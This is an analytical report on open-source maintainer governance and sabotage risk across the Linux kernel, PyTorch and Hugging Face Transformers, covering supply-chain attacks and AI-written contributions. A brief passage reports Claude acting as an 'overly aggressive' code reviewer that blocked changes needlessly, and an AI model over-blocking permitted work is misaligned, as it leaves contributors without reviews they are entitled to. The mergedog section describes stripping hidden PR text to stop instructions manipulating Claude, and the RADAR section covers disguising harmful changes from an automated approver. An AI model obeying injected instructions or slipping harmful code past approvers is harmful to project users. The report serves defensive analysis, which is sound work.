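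Another commenter replied that somebody senior approves a phishing test, and that employees have usually accepted such monitoring as a condition of their job. This is a good answer, because the researchers could have asked a few senior developers to approve and supervise the study without warning the reviewers. One person who had complained to the conference added that wasting the time of people who have not agreed to take part is itself a harm. The false names caused a separate problem, because kernel contributors make a legal declaration about their right to submit code, and the researchers had made it as people who did not exist.

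The University of Minnesota's computer science department suspended the research on 21 April, according to its *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021). The researchers withdrew the paper five days later, hours before the conference's organizers would have done so. The university still denied that the work was research on human subjects. In November a professor asked Kroah-Hartman and Cook whether the group could send patches again, and they refused. Patches from the university began to arrive the next month anyway, and developers found mistakes in them. By Kroah-Hartman's account, the university said in February 2022 that it had never provided the ethics training it had promised.

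Banning a whole university is a crude measure because it affects people who had nothing to do with the study and misses anyone who writes from a private address. The board's own audit likewise missed four patches that a visiting student had sent from a private account. The researchers later told the board about these patches, as Cook (2021) acknowledged in his reply. The patches came from a bug-finding tool, and maintainers had accepted none of them.

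The project has since added *Researcher Guidelines* to the Linux kernel documentation. Anyone may study public code and messages, but researchers must get developers' explicit agreement before experimenting on them. Researchers who send patches should explain how they found the problem, how it could arise on a running system and how they tested the fix. Newcomers should first ask an experienced developer to check a patch privately, and must do so if maintainers have told them their work needs it. These rules should reduce careless patches considerably but would hinder saboteurs much less, since a competent saboteur can supply a convincing explanation.

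On 29 April, a week after the board's statement, Kroah-Hartman was still repeating the false part of the accusation, in a text which said that commits from university addresses had been in bad faith. The developer Pavel Machek asked whether the kernel's developers owed the university an apology. Cook agreed that the wording was "sub-optimal" and pointed out that the board had publicly corrected it, but left any apology to Kroah-Hartman. Some of the suspicion also fell on people with no connection to Minnesota. The kernel developer Guenter Roeck told Lu that he was now much less inclined to accept minor fixes from people he didn't know.

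### The removals of October 2024

On 18 October 2024, Kroah-Hartman posted a change that deleted about a dozen people from the MAINTAINERS file. Tux Machines' *Linus Torvalds affirms expulsion of Russian maintainers* (2024) reports that all of them appeared to be Russian and most had Russian email addresses. The Insider's *11 Russians removed from Linux kernel software development project* gives the number as 11. Kroah-Hartman cited only "various compliance requirements" and wrote that those removed could come back if they provided sufficient documentation. He did not specify the requirements or the documents.

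Developers took this to mean the American and European sanctions against Russian companies. The main argument for the removals is that the law left little choice. Torvalds and Kroah-Hartman live in the United States, where people can face prosecution for dealing with a sanctioned company, whatever they think of its engineers. Torvalds backed the decision on 23 October in a message that referred to "Russian trolls" among the critics.

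Many of the critics objected to the way the project had handled the removals. Serge Semin, one of those removed, complained in a farewell message to the mailing list that the short explanation was very vague and that repeated attempts to get details from a senior maintainer had failed (quoted in Bottomley, 2024). In December, in *Public statement from LF Legal etc.?* (2024), a developer who posts as geert wrote that the reasons had apparently been discussed in a talk at an invitation-only meeting of maintainers in Vienna three months earlier. He was still waiting for a statement from the Linux Foundation's lawyers, a written procedure and a public apology to the people concerned.

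There was also an argument about whether Kroah-Hartman had removed the right people. In *It was EVERYONE who have .ru in their domain to be removed* (2024), a reader of the news site LWN who posts as kirr searched the old file for Russian addresses and argued that the addresses alone explained the removals. That can't be the whole explanation if some of those removed had other addresses. But kirr's list includes addresses at a university and at a public email provider, which don't show whether a person works for a sanctioned company. If Kroah-Hartman did choose people by email address, asking people who their employer was would have been a better test.

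Alexander Pevzner (2024), a developer in Moscow, said in the discussion that he was probably one of the trolls Torvalds had in mind. He had used Linux for about 30 years and written software that lets it use modern printers and scanners without special drivers. Torvalds's remark about trolls applied equally to him and to a paid account set up that week. Some of the protesters may well have been fake, but their complaint that no explanation had been given was correct regardless of who made it.

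Kroah-Hartman had not accused anyone of writing bad code, and the removals were not a response to any known attack. But without a fuller explanation, people could easily suspect the removed maintainers of misconduct, and the maintainers had no specific charge to answer. The removals may also have left some drivers without the person who knew them best. A project that needs to replace such a person may be less selective about volunteers, as Collin's experience with XZ Utils suggests.

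### Rust and public pressure

The third dispute began as a technical disagreement. Most of the kernel is written in C, which makes dangerous memory errors easy to make. A group of developers has been adding support for Rust, which prevents many of these errors. In early 2025 they proposed code that would let drivers written in Rust use the kernel's system for direct memory access (DMA), which lets devices read and write memory without going through the processor. Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the DMA code, rejected the proposal. The Rust developers had put their code outside his directory and promised to maintain it themselves, but he still objected. One of them then asked Torvalds or Kroah-Hartman to decide.

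Hector Martin, who maintained the kernel's support for Apple's Arm-based computers, lost patience first. On 4 February he wrote that if Torvalds gave no clear answer, the Rust developers should merge the code once it was ready and ignore what he called Hellwig's "overt attempt at sabotaging the project". He also took the dispute to social media. In *On community influencing*, the developer Simona Vetter (2025) quoted his message and opened a separate discussion about such tactics.

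Martin was open about his tactics, writing on 6 February that if shaming people on social media didn't work, someone should tell him what did. Torvalds (2025) replied that "maybe the problem is you". He said the existing process had problems but worked, and that "social media brigading" only made him want nothing to do with Martin's approach. Martin (2025) was still arguing with Vetter the next day. Soon afterwards, Martin asked to be removed as a maintainer.

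Campaigning is more defensible than Torvalds allowed. A contributor whom a subsystem maintainer has turned down can appeal to Torvalds, but Torvalds doesn't have to answer by a particular date, and the contributor may have months of work waiting. Publicity makes silence more awkward for the people in charge, and it can show that others share the problem.

But public pressure favors people with large followings, who may not be right about the code. Martin campaigned openly under an established identity, unlike the accounts that pressed Collin to hand over XZ Utils, but many people who respond to a public appeal will be strangers to the maintainer. If maintainers get used to giving way to crowds of strangers, an attacker can supply such a crowd. It is safer for maintainers to answer all technical arguments and ignore how many people repeat them. This is easier if someone with authority settles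 disputes promptly.

Martin's charge of sabotage was weak. Hellwig had objected openly, under his own name, and had altered nothing. A maintainer who blocks a change may be stubborn or mistaken, and a hostile one could use the same power to keep out a security improvement. But refusing changes is an ordinary part of a maintainer's job, so a refusal alone is not evidence of hostility.

Later in February, Torvalds broke the deadlock in favor of the Rust developers. One reader commenting on *Linus puts down the hammer* (2025) thought only somebody with greater authority could have resolved it. The publicity may have hurried Torvalds, but the Rust developers had already asked on the mailing list for a decision, so it's hard to give the campaign much credit. He was still merging fixes from the Rust developers in 2026, according to the kernel's public change log.

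### The suspension of Kees Cook

On 31 May 2025, Cook, who had published the Minnesota report four years earlier, sent Torvalds a pull request with four commits meant to make the kernel harder to attack. Torvalds looked at the tree they came from and found thousands of other commits that seemed to be forged.

Git, the system that stores the kernel's history, records both the author of a commit and its committer, the person who put it into the repository. It also computes an identifier for each commit from its contents, these records and the earlier commits. Cook's tree contained copies of Torvalds's commits with different identifiers. The copies still named Torvalds as the committer, which was false because he had not made them. The code itself was unchanged, according to Corbet (2025), in *Hardening fixes lead to hard questions*.

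Torvalds told Cook that he seemed to have "actively maliciously modified" his tree, words that Cook (2025) quoted in his reply. Torvalds also asked Ryabitsev, who runs kernel.org, to disable Cook's account there, and Ryabitsev did. Corbet notes that nobody had explicitly stated that a request from Torvalds was enough to disable an account. The suspension also left Cook unable to repair the tree that had caused it.

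Cook said he had no idea what had happened, although he had noticed that several of his trees would not merge properly. Torvalds (2025) thought the change "almost has to be intentional", because an ordinary rewriting of history in Git would have replaced his name with Cook's as committer. He allowed that a very badly broken script might be involved.

A script had caused the damage. Cook retraced his steps using Git's local record of past operations and reproduced the damage, down to the identifiers. He had been using b4, a tool that Ryabitsev maintains to help developers handle emailed patches. One of its commands looks for approvals that reviewers have sent since a maintainer stored a patch, and rewrites the commit to include them. Cook wanted to update one commit. The tool's output showed that it was working on 39, but he overlooked this and replaced the copy on kernel.org with the result.

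Ryabitsev (2025) said he was "100% convinced" that there had been no malicious intent. About 20 hours after Torvalds made the accusation, Ryabitsev apologized for his tool's part in the incident and said he would reinstate the account. Torvalds merged a corrected request from Cook the same day.

Cook cleared himself much faster than the Minnesota researchers did, largely because he had better evidence. Anyone could rerun his commands and get the same false records. Pakki had also blamed a faulty program, but Kroah-Hartman could not quickly confirm this and had good reason to distrust the group. Cook also had a long record of honest work, but it did not prevent his suspension. Nor should it have, because anyone who stole his account would have inherited the same reputation.

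Suspending the account first and investigating afterward was a sensible precaution. If an attacker had controlled Cook's tree, a day's delay could have been serious, whereas Ryabitsev could easily reverse a mistaken suspension. But instead of alleging malice, Torvalds could have said that the tree contained false records and that access would stop until someone explained them. News of the accusation spread quickly, along with speculation about an attack on the kernel.

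Torvalds discovered the false records when he noticed something odd in what he was about to merge. A valid signature would not have revealed the problem, since Cook really had sent the request. Afterward, Ryabitsev agreed to make b4 show which commits it is about to rewrite and refuse to rewrite any committed by someone else. Torvalds (2025) argued that no standard tool should ever give false information about a committer. Cook added stricter checks to his own scripts, as he explained in a comment on Corbet's article. Torvalds has continued to accept Cook's work, and the kernel's log for late 2026 includes a merge from Cook's tree on kernel.org.

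## PyTorch: written rules for maintainers, and what outsiders could reach

Ryabitsev disabled Kees Cook's kernel.org account at Torvalds's request, not under a written rule. PyTorch has written down much more about who holds authority and how they gain or lose it. The project began at Meta and is now hosted by the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Its governance rules are meant mainly to reward technical skill and to stop companies from buying influence. They provide much less protection against a maintainer who turns hostile or loses control of an account.

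### Who appoints whom

PyTorch divides its code into modules, each a separate repository or a directory in the main one. Under PyTorch's governance text, each module's maintainers can set their own procedures, but the core maintainers can veto any of their decisions. The core maintainers also administer the project's GitHub organization, which gives them technical control over other people's access.

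| Role | Who nominates | Who confirms | Who removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Nobody; anyone can take part | Nobody | Not covered |
| Module maintainer | Varies by module; without a local process, anyone can apply to the core maintainers | The module's maintainers or the core maintainers | The core maintainers, at anyone's suggestion |
| Core maintainer | Any core or module maintainer | The lead core maintainer | The lead or the core maintainers (the text supports both) |
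| Lead core maintainer | The core maintainers | The core maintainers, by ranked-choice vote | 75% of the core maintainers |

An application to the core maintainers must describe the candidate's code, reviews and design work, and include both positive and negative testimonials about how the candidate treats other people. The core maintainers learn more from this than they would from a count of commits, although the person who submits the application chooses the testimonials. They must then explain their decision in public.

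The rules for removing a core maintainer are less clear. One passage makes the lead responsible, while another has the core maintainers decide together, excluding anyone with a conflict of interest. The only conflicts listed are family and romantic relationships, so two colleagues from the same company could judge each other. The rules also include no procedure for suspending someone immediately, although a core maintainer who suspected that a colleague's account had been stolen could probably block it with administrator rights.

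### The file that grants permission

A file of merge rules determines who can approve changes to PyTorch, and the project's merge bot applies those rules when somebody asks it to merge a pull request. Adding someone to the public list of maintainers does not by itself let them approve anything. *Governance process been actualized*, a change to PyTorch's documentation, made the merge rules file the authoritative list of maintainers because the file "actually defines permissions".

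Each rule covers a set of files and names the people who can approve changes to them and the automatic checks that must pass. In an older copy of the rules, in PyTorch's *Move merge rules to yaml*, the rule for core maintainers covered every file in the repository and named four people. Under the governance text, one maintainer's approval is enough for an uncontroversial change. A saboteur would therefore have to mislead only one of the people who can approve changes to that file.

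The public list of maintainers may also stop matching the merge rules. PyTorch marks people who have stopped working on a module as emeritus after a period of inactivity set separately for each module. If nobody also edits the merge rules, a person who left years ago can still approve changes, and so can anyone who steals that person's account. Turnover is considerable. PyTorch's June 2026 list shows six former and five current maintainers for the build and testing machinery, and only former maintainers for sparse matrices and fast Fourier transforms.

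### Six commits and three votes

The build and CI module has its own rule for new maintainers, which PyTorch published in May 2026. A candidate must have landed at least six commits in the related part of the repository, including at least one in the last six months. Someone then opens a pull request that adds the candidate to both the public list and the merge rules file. Four conditions apply before anyone can merge it:

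- At least two business days have passed, so that most contributors have had a chance to see it.
- It carries the label for the CI module.
- No current maintainer objects.
- Current maintainers have given it at least three net votes, meaning votes for minus votes against. If a module has fewer than three maintainers, all of them must vote in favor.

A candidate who meets the commit requirement has worked on this code recently, and someone found the work acceptable. Six typo fixes count as much as six difficult bug fixes. The requirement does not establish who the candidate is, who pays them, what they intend or how well they protect their password. Jia Tan, who did useful work on XZ Utils for two years, would have met it easily. Meeting it is also weaker evidence than it used to be, because a code agent can write six acceptable commits very quickly.

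The vote is a better safeguard. Only current maintainers can vote, so sock puppets have no formal influence, and a candidate has to convince three people, whereas Jia Tan had to convince only one. But those three mostly see the same public record of helpful contributions, so they could all make the same mistake. The rule doesn't require them to have met the candidate or to work for different employers.

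Two business days is short notice for the power involved. When PyTorch first introduced merge rules, the two people who could approve CI changes had authority over folders including `.github`, which contains the merge rules file. Unless another rule prevents it, a CI maintainer can therefore approve a change to the list of people who may approve changes. The core maintainers could reverse such a change, but only after noticing it.

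### A new lead core maintainer

Soumith Chintala, who led PyTorch for years, announced in *leaving meta and pytorch* (2025) that he was leaving both Meta and the project. He recalled working as its designer, manager and release engineer, among other jobs. PyTorch's list still named him as lead core maintainer in mid-April 2026, more than five months later. The rules allowed this because a maintainer's position belongs to the person, not the employer. Membership "survives employment", according to *Alban Desmaison and Piotr Bialecki are now PyTorch Core Maintainers*.

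The core maintainers met on 2 May 2026 and voted to make Alban Desmaison lead core maintainer, according to *Lead Core Maintainer Change*. Desmaison was already a core maintainer and looked after several modules, including the one for CI. The announcement doesn't include the vote count or list any other candidates. The colleagues who chose him had worked with him for years, whereas Lasse Collin had no such group to turn to when he wanted help with XZ Utils.

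### How much still depends on Meta

At one time only Facebook employees could merge changes to PyTorch. According to an archived note to maintainers, this was because every merged pull request also updated Facebook's internal copy of the software, which outsiders could not be allowed to modify. Outsiders could ask a bot to merge a pull request that someone else had accepted. The governance text still says that only Facebook employees can trigger the commit process, but changes to the merge rules contradict this.

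PyTorch's *Add GitHub merge rules* let maintainers merge changes to certain folders on GitHub first and copy them into Meta's code afterward. *Add linalg related changes to merge rules* gave approval rights to linear algebra experts from another company, Quansight. Later, *Add merge_rule for "functorch" module* let contributors outside Meta approve changes to that module without a Meta employee. Its author admitted that the rule was incomplete, because people working on functorch often had to change core parts of PyTorch too.

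Meta's private code still affects what stays in the public project. In its May 2026 playbook on AI coding, PyTorch (2026) acknowledges that maintainers sometimes revert an outsider's change because it broke something inside Meta. The contributor can't see the code that failed and used to receive only the part of the error message that Meta could share. The PyTorch team plans to have an AI agent produce a small public test that reproduces each failure. These tests would help honest contributors considerably and let people outside Meta check the reason for a revert.

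Meta's internal testing has some security value because it checks each change against a large body of code that a saboteur can't study. But it will mainly catch changes that break something, so a backdoor that leaves ordinary behavior intact would probably pass.

Meta also employed five of the seven core maintainers when Desmaison and Piotr Bialecki joined the group. Of the other two, one worked at NVIDIA and one at Fireworks.ai, a company that serves AI models. *Core Maintainer Meeting Aug 15th, 2025* (2025) lists the same seven. The Meta employees had enough votes to make ordinary decisions if they agreed with one another, but they could not have removed the lead alone because that required six votes.

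Natalia Gimelshein, Horace He and Joe Spisak, a product director at Meta, had also become core maintainers by January 2026, according to Alban Desmaison's *New Core Maintainers Announcement*. An August conference notice from PyTorch (2026) lists Desmaison and another core maintainer, Edward Yang, as research engineers at Meta. No company has a reserved seat, but a company can try to get its employees chosen. Red Hat (2026) lists among its goals for the year having at least one engineer become an official committer or reviewer in an important part of PyTorch.

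PyTorch's build and test machines depend on several companies. In February the PyTorch Foundation (2026) said that staff effort, hardware and expertise from Meta, Amazon's cloud division, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA were critical to keeping its continuous integration (CI) running. It has also set up working groups on CI infrastructure and security. Spreading the work makes PyTorch less dependent on Meta, but more organizations then have to protect their part of the system.

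People outside Meta can approve changes in parts of PyTorch, and the formal rules give the company no special vote. Meta would still have a lot of influence over a disputed change, because it employs core maintainers and because the change must not break its private code.

### The May 2026 playbook for AI-written code

By May 2026, AI systems were writing many of PyTorch's pull requests. Edward Yang published the playbook on 30 May, after discussions at a meeting of the project's compiler developers. He called it half descriptive and half prescriptive, because some of the team already followed its practices and he wanted the others to do the same.

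For ordinary changes, the playbook makes a person responsible for every line, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and says that "the human should read every line of code." Authors can let a code agent fix small problems that a reviewer points out, but they must read the fixes and check that they work. A person should answer any question that a reviewer has taken the time to write. Reviewers should put routine questions to an AI system before asking the author.

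Yang had given a reason for this some months earlier. Writing as ezyang (2025), he argued that code review within a team should become mainly a "human alignment mechanism". If a colleague submits code with the needless error handling typical of language models, Yang could have an AI system remove it, but he comments because he also wants to influence the colleague. Such conversations help maintainers judge a newcomer too. If an agent writes both the code and the replies, maintainers learn little about the person who may later ask for approval rights.

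The playbook also covers people who use agents to open many pull requests at once, for example to work through a backlog of bugs. The team should first agree that the fixes are worth the reviewers' time, and the person running the agents should review the results before anyone else does. This is sensible because a single fix may look worthwhile even when a hundred would take a maintainer a month to review.

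PyTorch does not accept unreviewed AI-written code in its main repository. The team experiments with such code in separate repositories, where mistakes matter less. Even there, somebody must own the code, understand its design and keep it behind a human-designed interface, so that others could discard and rewrite it. The code should also pass an AI review. The playbook rules out unreviewed code from untrusted sources altogether.

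The team is willing to consider eventually making an exception for the main repository, allowing unreviewed code if a reviewed program can verify its output. This could work well for a calculation whose answer is easy to check. It would protect less against sabotage, because code can return a correct answer and also do something else, such as copy a password.

Other parts of the playbook were only plans. The most relevant to sabotage is a waiting period for code owners, the people who best understand a particular area. A change to that area would need some form of endorsement from its owner. If the owner did not respond within a set time, ordinary review would be enough. The aim is to stop people from rushing changes through before the owner has looked at them, and it would also hinder an attacker in a hurry. However, an attacker could wait until the period ran out, and modules with no active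 maintainer may have no owner to wait for.

The team also planned an AI checker to supplement human reviewers, who sometimes forget to check for specific problems such as an unannounced change to the public interface. By late October an AI system was reviewing code. In a post listed in *AI Agents* (Yang, 2026), Yang explains that Claude, Anthropic's model, had been "overly aggressive as a code reviewer" and needed guidance on which problems justify blocking a change. Yang's log of posts on AI agents recorded no launch by late November of either the waiting period or the automatic approval system that the playbook also proposes.

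### Automatic approval for trusted authors

The proposed system is an open-source version of RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which Meta uses to approve some internal code changes without a human reviewer. Meta built it because agents were producing more code than people could review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and that agents were responsible for most of the increase. Over the same period, reviewers got to a smaller share of changes within 24 hours.

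When an employee writes a change, RADAR checks that the author has a suitable role or enough recent work, and belongs to a team that handles emergencies. It excludes changes that touch certain files or contain certain phrases. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the change is to cause a serious failure, and by default only the 5% of changes with the lowest estimated risk can continue. A language model also checks the code. It must find no sign of danger and rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher that every part is of a safe kind, such as the removal of unused code. If the change passes, the author can merge it at once and a person reviews it later. Changes that meet stricter criteria need no human review.

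Changes written by bots follow a different route, with looser limits for bots with a good record. A set of instructions for Meta's code agent qualifies for the looser limits only if its changes have caused no serious failures in the previous 60 days and people have rarely reversed or rejected them. A daily limit still applies to sets that qualify.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues wrote. The merged changes caused serious failures a fiftieth as often as others, and engineers later reversed them a third as often. But RADAR picks the changes that look safest, so they should do better than the rest whether or not a person reviews them. A footnote gives more useful evidence. Its wording is ambiguous, but it seems to mean that experts examined every failure and concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none. The paper also claims that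 RADAR cut the median time to finish a change by "over 330%", which is impossible. This probably means that changes took several times as long when people reviewed them.

None of this evidence comes from PyTorch's public code, because RADAR excludes open-source changes. The playbook's remark that RADAR's approvals have been good must therefore refer to other work at Meta. RADAR also operates among employees, whom the company can identify, and Adams and colleagues measured accidents, not attempts to deceive RADAR. A saboteur would try to make a harmful change look routine, and the change could be as small as the stray full stop that switched off a protection in XZ Utils.

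For PyTorch, the playbook would limit automatic approval to maintainers who already have approval rights over the files they are changing. The stated purpose is to save time on easy reviews without relaxing the project's standard. The restriction would exclude newcomers and most people who had only begun to build a reputation, but it would not help if an attacker took over a maintainer's account. At present, an attacker with one stolen account should still need somebody else to approve a change. Under the proposal, a program could give that approval instead. The playbook does not specify whether an automatically approved change would also have to wait for the code owner. Requiring that would restore a human check in areas that have an active owner.

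### What outsiders could reach

PyTorch's rules for maintainers didn't apply to an attack in December 2022, because the attacker didn't need to change PyTorch's code. The attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI called torchtriton, the same name as a dependency that PyTorch distributed from its own site. People who used pip, the standard Python installer, to install the nightly version of PyTorch on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package instead of the real one. The stable version was not affected.

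The package could collect login keys, system settings and other files from the user's machine and send them to the attacker. According to PyTorch (2022), it did so only if the user's program loaded the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. In a statement recorded in Wiz's *pytorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022), the package's creator denied malicious intent and said the data had been deleted. Users could not confirm this, so it was safest to replace any key the package might have copied.

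PyTorch learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December and published a warning the next day. It renamed its dependency pytorch-triton and registered a harmless package on PyPI under the new name so that nobody else could take it. It also withdrew the nightly versions that relied on the old name, and asked PyPI to delete the malicious package and transfer ownership of torchtriton. These steps fixed the problem for this dependency, but any other package that a project distributes only from its own site could have the same weakness until the project claims its name on the public index.

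In January 2024, security researchers reported that outside contributors could reach machines used to build PyTorch. The main protection now is that the CI machines do not run code from an outsider's pull request until a maintainer approves the run.

*mergedog* (Yang, posting as ezyang, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that Yang wrote to help with this work. After a maintainer reads and approves a pull request, the tool approves the test runs, waits for the results and asks Claude to look into any failures. The maintainer's approval covers only the code as it stood at the time. If anyone without trusted status later adds code or a comment, the tool stops. This prevents a contributor from getting harmless code approved and then replacing it.

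Claude also reads the pull request's description and comments, which could contain instructions meant to manipulate it. The tool therefore passes it only text that was visible when the maintainer approved the change, and removes parts a reviewer could easily miss, such as collapsed sections. The tool also hides earlier versions of the code.

The tool treats its own changes as trusted, so code that Claude has just written can run on the build machines before a person has read it. In one case, Claude spent about four minutes on a two-file repair to an outsider's pull request, which saved the contributor another exchange that could have taken days. Before the merge, mergedog posts a summary of everything Claude did, and a person has to give the final command. Under the playbook's standard, that person must read the repair itself as well as the summary.

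People also decide when to overrule failed tests. One outside contribution had seven failures, which Claude attributed to network trouble, a timeout and tests that were already unreliable. Yang found this convincing and merged the change. He was probably right, since none of the failures involved the files that the contributor had changed. But a maintainer who gets used to such explanations may not look closely at the next one.

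The approval requirement also delays honest contributors. In *Workflows never approved for a week* (Partha-Shankar), an outside contributor reports that no tests had run on the latest version of a pull request that a maintainer had sorted and labeled about a week earlier. An October 2026 thread on PyTorch's developer forum contained a complaint that contributors had nowhere to turn when reviewers ignored their requests for approval. Another thread, on the growing number of pull requests, was still active in November. Maintainers could shorten the queue by approving test runs without reading the code first, but the requirement would then give the build machines little protection.

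## Hugging Face Transformers: reviewing a flood of AI-written contributions

By March 2026 Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading, training and running AI models, was also receiving more pull requests than its maintainers could review, and the company studied the problem. The library supports over 750 types of model (Ziadé, 2026, *Transformers Model Integration Contracts*). Many people load downloaded models with Transformers, so a harmful change could reach a large number of training and serving machines.

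### Who can merge a change

Transformers has published less than PyTorch about who holds authority. Its contribution guide, *Contribute to 🤗 Transformers*, explains at length how to prepare a change, but not who may merge one, how the project assigns reviewers, or how a contributor could become a maintainer.

One maintainer at a time is on "watch". More than a hundred issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests are active on any given day, and that person can usually sort through them all while the rest of the team works on longer projects, according to Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* (2026). The project's CI machines run only the tests that a change seems likely to affect. A maintainer starts the slower tests during review, as Hugging Face's *Pull request checks* explains.

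Authority seems to come mostly with a job at Hugging Face. The guide tells companies that want support for a new model on its release day to email the team at a Hugging Face address a few weeks ahead. The two sides then work on a private copy of the code until the release is ready, so outsiders have little chance to examine the code beforehand. The guide doesn't require maintainers to be employees, but it describes no other way to become a maintainer. PyTorch maintainers, by contrast, keep their position when they change employers.

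Relying on employees has some security benefits, because a company normally knows their legal names and can remove their access when they leave. Jia Tan, who took over much of XZ Utils without having to meet anyone, would have found it harder to pass a hiring process. But whoever owns the company also controls the project. In September 2026 NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that Hugging Face would remain an open platform and would not require NVIDIA's processors. Contributors who came to doubt this could copy the code and start their own project, but under the guide they have no say over who maintains the original.

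A company that runs a project can still publish its review rules, as NVIDIA does in *How to Submit a PR* for Megatron Core, a library for training large models. A file assigns each part of the code to a group of expert reviewers, two named groups give final reviews, and any member of one engineering team can merge a change after the required reviewers approve it. Publishing such rules lets users judge how many people an attacker would have to deceive, but it also shows attackers whose accounts are worth stealing.

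### The surge of 2026

In March 2026, a Transformers maintainer posted a screenshot on Slack showing dozens of the project's pull requests labeled "Code agent slop", and wrote, "I think we need to do something drastic." Maintainers had closed most of those pull requests within minutes of one another.

ScatterAI's newsletter item *Autonomous AI Agents Are Flooding Open-Source Repos With Junk PRs* (18 March 2026) reported that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that month that the company was getting about one new pull request every three minutes across its largest repositories. He said this made GitHub "literally unusable".

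If that rate had held day and night, the repositories would have received about 480 pull requests a day. Hugging Face's own study put the April figure for Transformers at about 167 a month. The study covered only that repository and apparently counted only the pull requests it classified as AI-written, but the gap is so large that Delangue was probably describing a busy spell.

### What Hugging Face found

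Hugging Face published the study on 30 April. A language model sorted 772 pull requests, sent between June 2025 and April 2026, by their titles and descriptions. Of these, 326 added features such as support for a new model, 299 fixed defects, 97 changed documentation, and 50 were other chores. The monthly number nearly quadrupled from about 44 in the third quarter of 2025. Documentation fell from 24% to 5% of the total, while features rose from 31% to 43%. The shift probably made reviewing harder, since a new feature takes longer to check than a translation.

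The researchers also looked for duplicates. One tool linked pull requests that referred to the same issue or had similar code or descriptions. Another compared them mainly by meaning. The tools grouped borderline cases differently, and an agent that used both produced better groups but required a very large amount of computing. In the clearest example, an issue asked for the same mechanical edit throughout the library, and 39 people each sent a nearly identical pull request for a different model. A reviewer would have had to do the same work 39 times, when one combined pull request would have been enough.

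The study does not report what share of the pull requests was useful, describing useful fixes only as "some few" and the rest as mostly noise. It also argues that a wrong fix can point to a real problem. If 28 pull requests report problems with how the library splits text into tokens (the units a model reads), that code probably needs attention. This is reasonable, but 28 agents built on a few similar models can all make the same mistake, so they are weaker evidence than 28 people who each ran into the problem.

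In an experiment called Transformers Thunderdome, the researchers had agents try to merge every open pull request into a separate copy of the library. The agents combined some duplicates and rejected other changes because the main code already contained them. The researchers then ran three small models on three standard tests with both the original library and the altered copy, and all nine scores were unchanged.

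Hugging Face acknowledges that the changes may have affected code that these tests never use. The tests were also very coarse. Two of the nine scores were zero in both versions, and every score was a multiple of 0.05, which would fit tests of only 20 questions each. The experiment does show that agents can reduce many duplicates to something a person could read.

### A stricter policy

A copy of the guide from 27 March already contains Hugging Face's policy on code agents. Version 5.11.0 of the documentation has the same wording, but the project had tightened the policy by version 5.14.0.

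| | March 2026 to version 5.11.0 | By version 5.14.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Asked not to submit "pure code agent PRs" | Asked not to use code agents to create issues or pull requests |
| Using agents for drafts and diagnosis | Explicitly allowed | No longer mentioned in the warning |
| Probably closed without review | Pull requests that appear fully agent-written | Pull requests that appear agent-written |
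| Autonomous agents | Asked not to open issues or pull requests | Same |
| People who break the rules repeatedly or maliciously | May be blocked | Same |

In April, Hugging Face reported that the guidelines were already helping considerably. The later change suggests that the improvement did not last or was not enough.

Further down, the same guide still says that "AI-assisted contributions are welcome." The person submitting the code must review every changed line, test it, disclose AI use, and get approval on the relevant issue before opening a pull request. The two passages are compatible if the second applies only to people who have contributed before, but a newcomer who reads only the second would misunderstand the policy. The guide is similarly unclear about small corrections. It says that fixes for typos in the documentation are welcome, but also that people should not open a pull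 request for a single typo.

The policy is also hard to enforce, because maintainers can usually judge only whether code looks agent-written. They may reject a good contribution from a newcomer with a stiff writing style and accept one from someone who hides an agent's involvement. The guide advises people to do things that agents can't do on their own, such as finding the exact commit that introduced a bug or writing a short program that reproduces it. Current agents can do much of this if their users ask, so a careful diagnosis no longer shows that a person did the work, though it still saves the reviewer time.

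### Why volume is a security problem

Hugging Face believes most people who send agent-written code mean well. Many are students or junior developers who can't tell whether the agent's work is correct. Their contributions can still make sabotage easier, because reviewing them uses up time maintainers need to examine everyone's changes.

If four times as many pull requests arrive and the team stays the same size, each gets a quarter of the review time on average. Maintainers can avoid this by closing the worst ones unread, as those at Transformers have done. But this favors pull requests that look professional, as a competent saboteur's would. Duplicates can also help a saboteur, because a maintainer who has read 20 harmless versions of a change is likely to skim the next one.

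Automatic tests can't make up for the lost attention. On 30 July 2026 a change to Transformers accidentally gave a model called UMT5 access, during training, to later parts of the text it was supposed to predict. Nothing crashed, and Ziadé reports that the bug stayed in the main code for almost two months. The project had over 88,000 tests for ordinary processors and ran more than 200,000 others daily on graphics processors. Running all of them on every pull request would keep too many expensive machines busy. There is no sign of malice, but a saboteur trying to spoil training unnoticed would want the same result.

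Ziadé proposed a check that needs less compute because it runs a very small version of each model. A replay of that period showed that it would have detected the UMT5 bug on all 597 commits. In a longer replay covering five months, a fixed set of these checks caught only one of five real bugs, according to PyTorchKR's *특정 프레임워크에서 모델이 버그없이 동작하는지를 확인하기 위한 Transformers 모델 통합 계약(MIC) 제안* (2026), a Korean summary of the work. The set missed the other four because it never called the functions that contained them. So far, the check reports failures but does not block merges.

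AI-written code also makes a contributor's track record less informative. A long record of helpful work like Jia Tan's used to be decent evidence of commitment, because few impostors had the patience to build one. Someone with a code agent can now produce much of the same work in a few evenings, for several projects and under several names. An account's age is still some evidence, because an agent can't make a new account two years old. But an attacker can have an agent keep an account active for two years with little effort.

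Jazzband, a group of Python projects, closed partly for this reason. It had given everyone who joined the power to change its code. Its founder, Jannis Leidel, wrote that only 1 in 10 AI-generated pull requests meets a project's standards, and that an organization that gives access so freely "simply can't operate safely anymore" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Jazzband was an extreme case, since most projects make newcomers wait for access, but many decide how long by looking at past contributions.

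Edward Yang (ezyang, 2026) proposes in *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* that each outside contributor get one chance at a maintainer's attention before having to provide "some more costly signal". He doesn't specify the signal, but a recommendation from someone the project already trusts might work, and would be harder to produce with an agent than another bug fix.

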